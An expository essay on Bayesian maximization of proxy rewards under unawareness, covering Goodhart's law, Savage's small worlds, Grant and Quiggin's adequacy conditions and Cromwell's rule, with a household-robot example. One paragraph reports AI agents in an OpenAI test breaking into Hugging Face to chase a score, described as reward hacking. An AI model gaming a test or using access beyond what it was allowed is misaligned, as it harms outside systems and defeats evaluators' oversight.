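# Unawareness and the Bayesian maximization of proxy rewards

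## Proxy rewards, Bayesian maximization and unawareness

A Bayesian agent is a decision-maker, human or artificial, that assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses, revises them as evidence comes in, and chooses the act with the highest expected payoff. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists use this as a standard of good reasoning. But the probabilities cover only the hypotheses the agent already has. If the truth lies outside them, the agent can follow every rule correctly and still end up in a disaster to which it gave no weight. The danger grows when the agent pushes hard to maximize a proxy for what somebody really wants.

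### Probability, evidence and expected reward

*Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson's philosophical book on reasoning with unknown possibilities, introduces the standard theory with the example of a conservationist in Australia who wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it or go on uprooting the plants by hand. The theory represents her uncertainty as credences, degrees of belief between 0 and 1. If her credence that the moth will eat the pear is 0.9, her credence that it won't must be 0.1. The Dutch book argument is a common defence of this requirement. If her credences break the rules of probability and she bets at odds that match them, someone can sell her a set of bets that lose her money whatever happens.

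Evidence changes credences through Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *e*,

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

The new probability of *h* is the old one, scaled up or down by how well *h* predicted the evidence compared with the average prediction across all the agent's hypotheses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the conservationist puts some moths in a cage with a cactus and they ignore it. She thinks this had a 0.2 chance if the moth will eat the pear in the wild, and a 0.8 chance if it won't. Then P(*e*) is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and her credence that it will eat the pear falls from 0.9 to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. The lost probability goes to her other hypothesis, and none of it can go to a hypothesis she doesn't have.

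To choose, she needs a number for how good each outcome is. Economists call it utility, and researchers who build artificial agents usually call it reward. The expected reward of an act *a* is the average of its rewards under the various hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities:

$$E[R(a)] = \sum_h P(h)\,R(a,h)$$

Bayesian maximization means choosing the act for which this number is highest. Its defenders point out that over a long run of similar choices the average result tends towards the expected one. They also have theorems which show that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions ranks options as if by expected utility. (One such condition is that a person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.)

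These arguments are about consistency, and a consistent view of the world can still be inaccurate. The conservationist's two hypotheses leave out the chance that the moth will attack native plants and become a pest itself. The moth that Australia released in the 1920s did wipe out the cactus, but importing other predators has sometimes turned out badly.

### Proxy rewards and Goodhart's law

Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want from an artificial agent, so they give it a reward function it can compute or let it learn one from feedback. Either way, the result is a proxy reward, a function that stands in for what the designers want.

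The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the looser form now known as Goodhart's law, a proxy stops tracking its goal once somebody optimizes it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes four mechanisms behind this. The mildest is regressional. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a worse team than the general link between height and skill led him to expect, because an extreme score on an imperfect proxy is partly luck. In causal failure, the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy does not change the goal, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain. In adversarial failure, other agents manipulate the proxy. In extremal failure,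 optimization leaves the range of cases in which the proxy and the goal were correlated, so the failure may appear only when optimization becomes strong.

Bayesian reasoning handles regressional failure well. Suppose each candidate's true quality has mean 0 and variance 1, and its measurement is the true quality plus or minus 10 with equal probability. A naive optimizer chooses a candidate that measures 10.8 over one that measures −8.7. A Bayesian knows that true qualities more than about 3 from zero almost never occur, so it infers true qualities of about 0.8 and 1.3 and chooses the second candidate. Bayesian reasoning would also handle extremal failure if the agent's probabilities covered the ways an extreme plan can go wrong.

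Demski and Garrabrant hold that trusting the Bayesian estimate makes sense only under realizability, the assumption that the agent's prior (its probabilities before the evidence) gives the true environment at least some probability. The opposite case, in which no hypothesis in the space is true, is called misspecification. They also doubt that a prior can account for the faults of proposals that were optimized to look good under it. This doubt seems right, because searching for the plan that scores best under a set of beliefs unavoidably also selects for plans with faults that those beliefs leave out.

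In July 2026, agents running on models from the AI company OpenAI pursued a test score in a way that did not serve the test's purpose, breaking into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing whether the models could exploit given software flaws by themselves. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says the agents instead looked for solutions online, and classes this as reward hacking, which means earning reward by an unintended route. About 700 agents took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026), for which outside researchers studied the agents' transcripts. The researchers thought the agents' main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents had misjudged the scorer, and their scores did not improve, according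 to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The incident is a concrete example of agents seeking a score by a route that the designers had not provided for, but it is not evidence about Bayesian agents, because nobody has shown that these agents held explicit priors or maximized an expected reward.

### A robot with three plans

In a simpler, imaginary case, a household robot must choose between plan A, which is what it usually does, plan B, which changes the routine modestly, and plan C, which changes it drastically. It has two hypotheses about what its owner wants, H1 and H2, and gives each probability 1/2. The owner's true reward is a third function, H3, which depends on a feature of the household that the robot has never represented, such as the fact that some of the clutter is irreplaceable.

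| | Plan A (usual) | Plan B (modest change) | Plan C (extreme) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward under H1 (probability 1/2) | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Reward under H2 (probability 1/2) | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Expected reward, as the robot computes it | 5 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| True reward, H3 | 5 | 6 | −50 |

The robot compares 5, 6.5 and 10.5 and picks C. It ends up with −50, even though it makes no mistake in arithmetic or probability.

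Even if the robot had learned for certain which of H1 and H2 fits the owner better, it would still have chosen plan C, which is the best plan under both. The owner would also have had good reason to trust the robot after watching it choose between plans A and B for years, because the proxy is exactly right about A and off by only half a point about B. The failure is extremal in Demski and Garrabrant's sense. The robot expects to gain 4 over plan B by choosing plan C, but it actually loses 56.

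### Uncertainty, zero probability, omission and unawareness

"The robot did not consider H3" could mean several things that are easy to confuse. The conservationist's case shows how they differ. She needs to take into account that the moth might eat native plants.

She might list this possibility and give it a probability of, say, 0.05. She is then uncertain between listed hypotheses, and her calculation includes the possible damage, weighted by its probability.

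She might consider the idea and rule it out, listing it with probability zero, perhaps because a colleague has assured her that the species eats nothing but cactus.

Or she might know that moths can change their diet but use planning software that allows only two outcomes. The hypothesis space she calculates with then omits the truth, although she could state it.

Alternatively, the idea may never have occurred to her. Only this last condition is unawareness. In *Unawareness*, a short survey of the economic literature, Schipper (2014) describes it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. He distinguishes it from the older concepts of risk and ambiguity. Under risk, a decision-maker can put probabilities on all the relevant contingencies. Under ambiguity, she can conceive of them but struggles to put probabilities on them. Under unawareness, she cannot even conceive of them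 all.

Someone who is unaware of the truth has a hypothesis space that omits it, but a hypothesis space can also omit a truth its user is aware of, as the planning software shows. Zero probability, omission and unawareness may all lead her to release the moth, but each needs a different repair. If she gave the possibility probability zero, she must withdraw that judgement, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability and so can't raise it above zero. If her software left the possibility out, she can add a column for it. If she never thought of it, she has to think of it before she can judge it or add it.

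Steele and Stefánsson use a broader notion of limited awareness. For them, a person is aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection, so absent-mindedness counts as limited awareness. One of their historical cases shows that awareness is relative to a decider and a time. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people saw imported coal as a viable alternative. Scientists had discovered in the nineteenth century that human activity could warm the climate, but this possibility played no part in the decision. Likewise, a robot's designers may be well aware of a feature of which the robot is unaware.

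Economists call an event null for a person if what her options yield in that event makes no difference to her choices. According to Schipper (2011), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, an observer can use this idea to tell unawareness from zero probability by behaviour alone, because a decision-maker is unaware of an event exactly when her choices reveal both the event and its negation to be null. A conservationist who is certain that native plants are safe ignores what her options yield if the moth attacks them, but she cares a great deal what they yield if it does not. If she has never thought of the matter, what her options yield in either event makes no difference to her choices.

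The test requires care, because offering her a bet on damage to native plants would give her the idea. Someone who knows what an agent has missed may also have no reason to tell it. In the model of Francetich and Schipper (2025), *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, a buyer, such as a government ordering a novel weapon system, has not thought of some of the costs a contractor might face. Contractors with unexpectedly high costs gain by mentioning that such costs are possible, since otherwise the buyer's terms would not suit them. If the buyer has overlooked only unusually low costs, no contractor gains by mentioning them, and the buyer never finds out.

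It is tempting to treat unawareness as a special setting inside the ordinary framework, a matter of choosing the right probabilities over one fixed set of states. Schipper's survey reproduces a short proof, due to Dekel and colleagues in 1998, that this cannot work. It starts from four assumptions:

1. A person who is unaware of an event does not know it, and does not know that she does not know it.
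2. Nobody ever knows that she is unaware of some specific event.
3. A person who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.
4. Everybody knows the trivial event, the one that contains every state.

Suppose a person is unaware of some event E. By the third assumption, she is unaware of her own unawareness of E. By the first, she then does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of E. But by the second, "she does not know that she is unaware of E" is true in every state. That makes it the trivial event, so by the fourth assumption she knows it. This is a contradiction, so in such a model nobody is ever unaware of anything.

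One could dispute the assumptions, though the fourth is very weak and ordinary probabilistic belief satisfies it. Economists have usually responded by giving up the single set of states. Schipper illustrates this with the sale of a firm worth $100 a share. The owner is aware of a lawsuit that would lower the price by $20, but has never thought of an innovation that would raise it by $20. The buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. One way to model them is to give each a smaller state space in which the other's possibility cannot be expressed. Similarly, the robot's state space cannot express H3.

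### Optimizing less hard or enlarging the model

One remedy is to enlarge the robot's model until it contains H3, or at least something like it. Another is to keep the model and optimize less hard. Soft optimization means using decision rules that deliberately stop short of maximizing the proxy reward. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the higher-scoring ordinary actions instead of taking the top-scoring action. A robot that settled for plan B would have earned 6 instead of −50.

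An onlooker who knows about the possibility in the last row of the table will readily recommend plan B, but the robot is unaware of that possibility. By the robot's own calculation, plan B lowers expected reward by 4 points and brings no benefit, so the standard theory gives it no reason to choose that plan. The theory assumes that the list of possibilities is settled before the calculation starts. Leonard Savage, who gave the theory its classic form, meant it for "small worlds" in which somebody has already drawn up such a list.

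The robot might suspect that its list is incomplete. A person can know that there are probably things she has never thought of, even though she can't name one, and Schipper allows for this. The difficulty is explaining how this suspicion affects the robot's choice. It may work as one more hypothesis, with its own probability and rough payoff. In that case the robot has begun to enlarge its model, and choosing plan B is ordinary maximization over a longer list. Or caution may be rational without such a hypothesis, in which case rational choice under unawareness involves something that expected reward leaves out.

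## Savage's restriction of decision theory to small worlds

Savage set out his theory and its restriction to small worlds in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). The book also contains a few difficult pages on when a simplified decision problem can stand in for the real one.

### States, acts and consequences

Savage builds his theory from states, consequences, and acts. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person deciding. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state, so two acts with the same consequences in every state count as one act.

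In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and must either use a sixth, unbroken egg or waste it.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | Five-egg omelet |

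The cook might not know whether one rotten egg spoils the whole omelet. In that case, Savage uses four states instead of two, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether one rotten egg spoils the omelet. The cook might also have to choose what to do after a disaster, such as having toast or taking the family to a restaurant. Savage then splits the act "break it into the bowl" into several acts, each with its own plan for the disaster. Both changes enlarge the table, and the cook can make them only after thinking of the difficulty.

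### What Savage said about small worlds

A decision in Savage's sense is the choice of a complete plan, which includes every later choice. He sums this up with the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasts it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its limit, the first proverb would require a person to consider every possible policy for the rest of her life, in full detail and for every state the world might be in, and choose one now. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" (p. 16) because no human being could come close to doing it. He writes that planning a picnic or playing chess in this way is also "utterly beyond our power", even after we reduce the states and acts as far as is reasonable.

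Savage therefore proposed that people take decisions one at a time, each within a world small enough for them to work out the consequences of their options before choosing. He could not formulate criteria for choosing such a world. He thought the choice was a matter of judgement and experience, and that people largely agree on it in practice.

Later writers have used these remarks to support a stronger claim. Ken Binmore writes in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) that Savage dismissed any use of the theory outside small worlds as "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous". Brighton and Gigerenzer read the second phrase in much the same way in *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds?* (2012). In Savage's book, both phrases describe the "look before you leap" principle carried to extremes. Savage's son offers a milder reading in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic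 Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). He takes his father to have meant that the axioms yield optimal choices only where one can list every bridge one might meet and the chance of meeting it.

The milder reading fits Savage's practical advice. But the reason he gives is the limit of human capacity, and he does not say that the theory would mislead somebody who could carry out the whole task. He even holds that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle. If capacity were the only obstacle, a fast enough computer could overcome it by handling a larger table. A faster computer would not help with a possibility that nobody has conceived, because the table would have no row or column for it.

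### When a small world agrees with the grand world

Savage's technical treatment starts from an idealized "grand world", in which a person makes a single decision, how to live, taking everything relevant into account. He says he speaks of it "tongue in cheek". He gets a small world from it by no longer distinguishing between some of its states. Suppose only one egg in a dozen is brown, and the cook cares only about that one. "The brown egg is rotten" is a single state of her small world, but it covers 2,048 states of the world of twelve eggs, because each of the other eleven may be rotten or not. Savage distinguishes this from ignoring some states outright, which he thinks may be useful when a person regards them as virtually impossible.

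Consequences also lose detail. Savage imagines a man, Jones, who can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. The simplest analysis treats these as three definite enjoyments. But how much Jones will enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets the long vacation he hopes for in a warm region, and he would regret buying either car if illness in the family left him short of money. The consequence "convertible" is therefore an act with uncertain results, although Jones treats its results as certain. Savage defines every small-world consequence as a grand-world act.

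This definition gives a procedure for finding what a small-world act really yields. Let *s* be the true state of the grand world and let $\bar{s}(s)$ be the small-world state that contains it. One looks up the consequence that the small-world act $\bar{f}$ assigns to $\bar{s}(s)$, and then looks up what that consequence yields in *s*:

$$f(s) = \big[\bar{f}(\bar{s}(s))\big](s)$$

Savage ranks small-world acts by the expected value of the grand-world acts that correspond to them. A small world is a microcosm if the preferences among its acts satisfy his seven postulates, its probabilities equal those of the grand world, and the utility of each of its consequences equals the expected value of the corresponding grand-world act. A small world that satisfies the postulates is a pseudo-microcosm, whether or not its probabilities and utilities match in this way.

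Extending Jones's case with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Jones thinks there is a 0.4 probability that his employer will close for the whole summer, which would give him his vacation. The convertible is worth 12 to him if the firm closes and 2 if it stays open. A colleague offers him a choice between two free raffle tickets. The closure ticket wins the convertible if the firm closes, and the open-office ticket wins if it stays open.

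| | Firm closes (0.4) | Firm stays open (0.6) | Expected value, coarse description | Expected value, grand world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure ticket | Convertible, worth 12 | Nothing | 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 | 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 |
| Open-office ticket | Nothing | Convertible, worth 2 | 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |

The coarse description gives the convertible a single value, its average of 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 2 = 6. On that basis Jones should take the open-office ticket, which is more likely to win. Once he remembers what he wants the car for, he should take the closure ticket, which is worth four times as much. Both calculations use correct probabilities, and 6 is the correct average value of the car. The first calculation is wrong because it multiplies the probability of winning by that average, as if winning and the car's value were independent.

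Savage derived the probabilities that a person's small-world preferences imply. If *g* and *h* are two consequences, with *h* the better one, then the implied probability of an event *B* is

$$Q(B) = \frac{E(h - g \mid B)\,P(B)}{E(h - g)}$$

Here *g* is "nothing" and *h* is the convertible, so the implied probability that the firm closes is 12 × 0.4 / 6 = 0.8. An onlooker who saw Jones choose among such tickets and took the convertible for a fixed prize would conclude that Jones thinks closure is twice as likely as he really does. With 0.8 in place of 0.4, the coarse calculation gives the right value for the closure ticket, 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. Savage proved that in any pseudo-microcosm the utilities agree with those of the grand world, which he found somewhat surprising, but that the probabilities may not.

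They agree when, for every event *B* in the small world that has positive probability and every pair of consequences *f* and *f′*,

$$E(f - f' \mid B) = E(f - f')$$

In words, learning which small-world event has occurred must not change how much better one consequence is than another. Jones's raffle violates this condition, since the convertible is better than nothing by 6 on average but by 12 if the firm closes. An ordinary lottery satisfies it, because the number drawn does not affect what a car is worth to the winner.

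Savage thought people were unlikely to mistake a pseudo-microcosm for a real one. He was uneasy, though, because he saw no way to verify that a pseudo-microcosm is a real microcosm without "taking the grand world much too seriously". Checking two consequences whose value is the same in every state of the grand world would be enough, but he conceded that such consequences hardly make sense without a grand world either. He called the lack of a usable criterion "ground for caution". The difficulty is worse for an unaware agent, which cannot describe the larger world it would need to compare with its small one.

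### Does coherence justify a small-world choice?

Binmore thinks that economists have overlooked how much this restriction matters. He compares them to people who insist on using Euclid's geometry for the whole surface of the earth. The angles of a small triangle on the ground add up to almost exactly 180 degrees, but those of a very large one can add up to much more. Savage's postulates require only that a person's decisions be consistent with one another, but scientists sometimes accept inconsistency for the sake of accuracy, as physicists do when they use both relativity and quantum theory.

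In Binmore's reading, Savage relied on work that a person does before the postulates apply. She imagines every way events might unfold and asks what she would believe after each. The answers will usually conflict, and she adjusts them until they fit together. Savage did something like this himself when he revised his answers to a set of choices after the economist Maurice Allais showed that they were inconsistent. Once the person's beliefs are consistent, she can work backwards to a single prior that yields them all, and Bayes' rule is then a bookkeeping device that saves her from memorizing them.

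A person who has considered every possibility cannot later be surprised by one she left out. Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, calls a world small if it is always feasible to consider every possibility in advance, and large if it is not. His main example of a large world is science. He says nobody would argue that Newton should have considered that speeds close to that of light do not simply add up.

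Binmore also proposes what a person might do after such a surprise. Her old probabilities only set limits on the probabilities of the new events she now has to assess. He illustrates this with an urn that holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in unknown proportion, so the probability of white lies somewhere between 0 and 2/3. He would evaluate a bet on white by some average of the two limits, which departs from expected utility. The proposal covers only the period after the surprise, so it would not have stopped the household robot from choosing plan C.

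Bayesians reply that people always make decisions in a simplified model, never in the grand world, and that a model's incompleteness doesn't excuse incoherent choices within it. Savage seems to have held a similar view, since he wanted the postulates mainly to "police" his own decisions for consistency. Brighton and Gigerenzer's examples are also compatible with this view. A manufacturer looking for the can that holds 12 ounces of soup with the least tin can prove that a design is optimal, whereas an aircraft maker designing a flight control system can't foresee all the operating conditions. But the aircraft maker still needs a design, and an inconsistent analysis would not make the aircraft safer.

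The reply is right about consistency, but it does not show that the recommended act is a good one. Grant and Quiggin add that formal methods tend to simplify more severely than informal ones. A rule of thumb can cover a broad, vaguely defined range of considerations, but a formal analysis needs a prior over all combinations of whatever it includes, so it usually includes rather little. This weakens the reply, because even if everybody simplifies, some may leave out more than others.

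Shafer (1986) argues in *Savage Revisited* that people construct small worlds, just as they construct the probabilities and preferences they use within them, so the modeler must justify the small world. He treats an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares the decision at hand with a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance. Sometimes the analogy is convincing, and sometimes another argument is better. On this view, the robot's calculation of 10.5 for plan C is convincing only to the extent that its situation resembles a gamble with two known outcomes. The resemblance is poor because the robot, unlike a gambler, does not know every possible outcome.

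The philosopher Jim Joyce has tried to make the theory fit small-world decisions. *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) reports his objection that a rival formulation by David Lewis does not apply to the small-world decisions people face in real life. The encyclopedia entry *Savage, Leonard James* credits Joyce with a version of expected utility that can use summary small worlds in place of fully detailed ones. Savage had assumed that for any outcome there is an act that produces it in every state, which is unrealistic and leaves no room for risk as a consequence in its own right. Joyce instead requires that the person's preferences can be extended coherently. This improves the foundations, but the robot easily meets the requirement, because its preference for plan C extends coherently to a richer world in which it is certain that all the clutter is replaceable.

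### Conditions under which unawareness does no harm

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, asked when a person of limited awareness chooses as she would if she were fully aware. They describe the world with simple propositions. Nature settles some, such as whether the fourth named storm of the year hits Galveston at full strength. The person settles others, such as whether she insures her house in Houston against flood. She is aware of only some propositions of each kind. Her small world is adequate if the best strategy within it is part of the best strategy for a fully aware person with the same tastes.

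Two conditions are together sufficient. The first restricts her utility. Write $u_r$ for the utility of the consequences she is aware of and $u_u$ for the utility of the others. Total utility must have the form

$$u = u_r + u_u + k\,u_r u_u$$

where *k* is a constant, and $1 + k u_r$ and $1 + k u_u$ are always positive. If the hidden part stays fixed, adding one unit to $u_r$ adds $1 + k u_u$ to the total, which is more than zero. Hidden matters may raise or lower the stakes, but they can never make the better of two visible consequences the worse one. The hidden part must also depend only on hidden events and hidden choices, so nothing she knowingly does may affect it.

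The second condition, belief independence, says that the events she is aware of are probabilistically independent of those she is unaware of. The proof is short. When *k* is not zero, the formula above can be rewritten as

$$1 + k u = (1 + k u_r)(1 + k u_u)$$

Independence makes the expectation of this product equal to the product of the expectations, so she can make the best choice about the visible factor without knowing anything about the hidden one. When *k* is zero, the two parts add, and she doesn't need independence.

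One case that satisfies the first condition is a person whose consequences are sums of money and whose attitude to a given gamble does not depend on how rich she is. Suppose a loss of *L* units weighs $e^L$ with such a homeowner, so that she wants the average weight to be as low as possible. A storm has probability 0.1 and would cost her 2 units, and full insurance costs 0.5. She has not thought of the risk of losing her job, which would cost another unit and also has probability 0.1. With these invented numbers, the average weights are:

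| | Job risk left out | Job loss independent of the storm | Job loss exactly when the storm strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured | 1.65 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Uninsured | 1.64 | 1.92 | 2.91 |

If the two risks are independent, her oversight does no harm, because the hidden risk multiplies both entries by the same factor and she is still slightly better off uninsured. But if the storm that floods her house also closes her workplace, she should clearly buy the insurance.

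Grant and Quiggin extend the result to a person who becomes aware of more propositions over time. If the conditions hold at every stage, she never finds that an earlier strategy was wrong given what she knew of events at the time. Telling her about the missing propositions sooner would only add to her calculations. If the conditions fail, telling her may improve her choices, and Grant and Quiggin suggest she might also supplement expected utility with rules of thumb such as the precautionary principle.

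They call their conditions "quite stringent", which seems fair. They also cite Bordley and Hazen, who argued that when similar conditions fail, preferences within the restricted model may violate expected utility. Jones's raffle shows how this can happen. If the prize is the convertible, he prefers to bet that the firm will close. If the prize is an amount of cash worth the same to him either way, he prefers to bet that it will stay open. Under the coarse description, he seems to have contradictory beliefs about the same event.

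### The robot's small world and the effect of harder search

In the household robot's table, "Plan C under H1, reward 12" looks like a sure consequence, but in Savage's grand world it is an act whose result depends on whether some of the clutter is irreplaceable. If all of it is replaceable, the three plans are worth the averages the robot computes, which are 5, 6.5 and 10.5. If some of it is irreplaceable, they are worth 5, 6 and −50.

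The robot's small world fails the microcosm test more badly than Jones's raffle does. Savage could prove that utilities agree because he took a small world's preferences from the grand world. The robot has no preferences over the grand world and computes its ranking from H1 and H2 alone, so even the utilities may be wrong. For an onlooker who thinks there is one chance in five that the clutter is irreplaceable, plan C is worth 0.8 × 10.5 − 0.2 × 50 = −1.6, and plan B is worth 0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.4. Plan C beats plan B only if that chance is below one in fifteen.

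Grant and Quiggin's condition on utility fails too, since the hidden feature reverses the ranking of plans B and C. But plan B is better than plan A whether or not the clutter is replaceable, so the robot's small world is adequate for choosing between those two, whatever the probabilities. Whether a small world is adequate thus depends on which acts are available. The owner's confidence in the robot came from choices between A and B, and that experience does not bear on C.

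This gap becomes more dangerous as the robot searches harder. Suppose it can choose among a thousand plans. Of these, 990 resemble A and B, score between 5 and 7 on the proxy reward, and are about as good as their scores suggest. The other ten involve clearing out the clutter, and they all score above 10 because the proxy does not count the loss. If the robot examines ten plans drawn at random with replacement and takes the one with the highest score, it has about a 10 percent chance of choosing a harmful plan. The chance rises to 63 percent if it examines a hundred and to over 99 percent if it examines five hundred, though the model is equally incomplete in all three cases. An owner who tested twenty random plans beforehand would have had an 82 percent chance of finding nothing wrong.

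The example assumes that the harmful plans score higher than the others. If the omitted feature were unrelated to the score, the robot would choose a harmful plan about 1 percent of the time, however many plans it examined. But it is often reasonable to expect a connection, because protecting something valuable usually takes effort or rules out convenient options. A robot that doesn't represent the valuable thing can save that effort and use those options, which raises its score on everything it does represent. Savage left the choice of small worlds to judgement and experience, and for ordinary decisions people's experience covers the kinds of acts they are considering. A strong search tends to select plans outside that experience, because the plans people have already tried seldom score highest.

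## Cromwell's rule and the grain of truth

The household robot learns about its owner as it works, but under Bayes' rule it can't discover H3 for itself, however long it works and whatever it sees.

### Why a probability of zero never recovers

Bayes' rule can only scale a hypothesis's old probability up or down, so a probability of zero stays at zero:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h) \times 0}{P(e)} = 0$$

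A hypothesis *h* with probability 1 also keeps that probability, because its rivals have probability 0 and stay there. The one exception is when the observed evidence *e* has probability 0 under *h*. Then P(*e*) is also 0, so Bayes' rule divides by zero and gives no posterior.

Suppose a stranger owns two fair coins and one coin with heads on both sides. He picks one and tosses it three times, and it comes up heads each time. An onlooker who thinks the stranger picked the coin at random starts with a probability of 1/3 for the two-headed coin and ends with 0.8. A second onlooker takes it for granted that the coin is fair, so she gives the two-headed coin a probability of zero, and no number of heads would change that.

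The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised people to give no hypothesis a probability of 0 or 1 unless it is logically false or true. He named this Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley would give a probability of perhaps one in a million to the moon being made of green cheese, because if he gave it zero, even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change his mind. If each independent sample is a hundred times more probable on a cheese moon than on a rocky one, three samples raise the odds from one in a million to about even, and a fourth raises them to 100 to 1.

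Nobody can follow the rule for every hypothesis at once. A coin's chance of heads might be any number between 0 and 1, and a person who gave each of these numbers a positive probability would soon exceed a total of 1. This turns out to be a minor problem. The more serious limit is that Cromwell's rule applies only to hypotheses somebody has already listed. The robot obeys it perfectly, since it gives H1 and H2 a probability of 1/2 each. To set aside one in a million for H3, it would first have to think of H3. (It could set something aside for "none of the above", but that hypothesis does not predict any particular evidence.)

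### What positive probability on the truth guarantees

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the phrase "grain of truth" for positive prior probability on the true hypothesis. The easiest way to see why a grain of truth is valuable is to score predictions with log loss. A forecaster who gave probability *p* to what then happened loses −ln *p*, measured in nats, which is 0 if *p* was 1 and about 0.69 if *p* was 1/2.

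Let μ be the true hypothesis and *w* its prior probability. The agent's probability for a whole sequence of observations *x* is the weighted average over all its hypotheses:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(x) \;\ge\; w\,\mu(x)$$

The inequality holds because μ is one of the hypotheses in the sum and the other terms are never negative. Taking logarithms and changing signs gives

$$-\ln \xi(x) \;\le\; -\ln \mu(x) + \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

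The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities the agent gave to each observation in turn, so −ln ξ(*x*) is the agent's total log loss. If the agent gave the truth a prior weight of *w*, this loss exceeds that of someone who knew the truth from the start by at most ln(1/*w*). That limit is 4.6 nats at *w* = 0.01 and 13.8 nats at one in a million, and there is no limit at *w* = 0.

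The bound does not grow with the number of observations. For yes-or-no observations, the average extra loss in a round is at least twice the square of the error in the agent's probability. An agent that starts with probability 0.01 on the truth will therefore, on average, be wrong by 0.1 or more in at most 230 rounds, even if it makes a million predictions.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem needs only absolute continuity, a condition slightly weaker than positive weight. The truth is absolutely continuous with respect to the agent's beliefs if every event to which the agent gives probability zero really has probability zero. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, base their definition of a grain of truth on this condition. They also define a strong version that requires positive weight *w* on the truth.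 Positive weight ensures that the true probability of an event is never more than 1/*w* times the agent's. This inequality implies absolute continuity, and the ln(1/*w*) bound follows from it.

An agent can predict well without absolute continuity. Suppose it spreads its probability evenly over all possible chances of heads. It then gives zero probability to the event that the share of heads tends to exactly one half, which is certain to happen if the coin is fair. Yet after 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, its cumulative log loss is only about 4 nats higher than that of an agent that knew the coin was fair, and the excess grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses. The excess stays small because the agent gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. An agent that gives zero probability to some neighbourhood of the truth does much worse.

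### A fair coin modelled as a biased one

Suppose an agent has only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 40 percent of the time and that it lands heads 60 percent of the time. It gives each a probability of 1/2, and the coin is in fact fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60 percent hypothesis by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If *H* and *T* are the numbers of heads and tails,

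$$\ln\frac{P(0.6 \mid \text{tosses})}{P(0.4 \mid \text{tosses})} = (H - T)\,\ln 1.5$$

After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100. Since ln 1.5 is about 0.4, the logarithm of the odds is typically around 40 in either direction, which means odds of more than 10¹⁷ to 1. In about nine runs out of ten, the agent is more than 99 percent sure of one of its two hypotheses, both of which are false. If the tossing never stops, the agent keeps switching between near certainty in one hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

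On average, each false hypothesis adds 0.02 nats of loss per toss compared with the truth. By the end of the 10,000 tosses, the agent has lost nearly 190 nats more than if it had known the coin was fair. If it had given the fair coin a prior probability of just 0.01, this extra loss would have been at most 4.6 nats. After 1,000 tosses with heads ahead by 32, the odds in favour of the fair coin over the 60 percent hypothesis would already have been more than 20,000 to 1.

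The data clearly fit neither hypothesis. If heads came up 60 percent of the time, 10,000 tosses would produce about 6,000 heads, give or take 50, and the agent has seen perhaps 5,050. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another, and 5,050 heads are far more probable at 60 percent than at 40. The agent's growing confidence reflects this comparison, not how well either hypothesis fits the data.

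### When the nearest hypothesis wins, and when it does not

The coin example is unusual because both hypotheses are equally far from the truth. If one is nearer, statisticians usually expect the agent's probability to concentrate on it, an idea that goes back to Robert Berk's work in the 1960s. Distance here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra log loss per observation from using the hypothesis instead of the truth. For the 60 percent hypothesis and a fair coin, this is the 0.02 nats mentioned above. If the agent also considered a chance of 45 percent, with a divergence of only 0.005 nats, it would eventually become nearly certain of that hypothesis, the best approximation it has.

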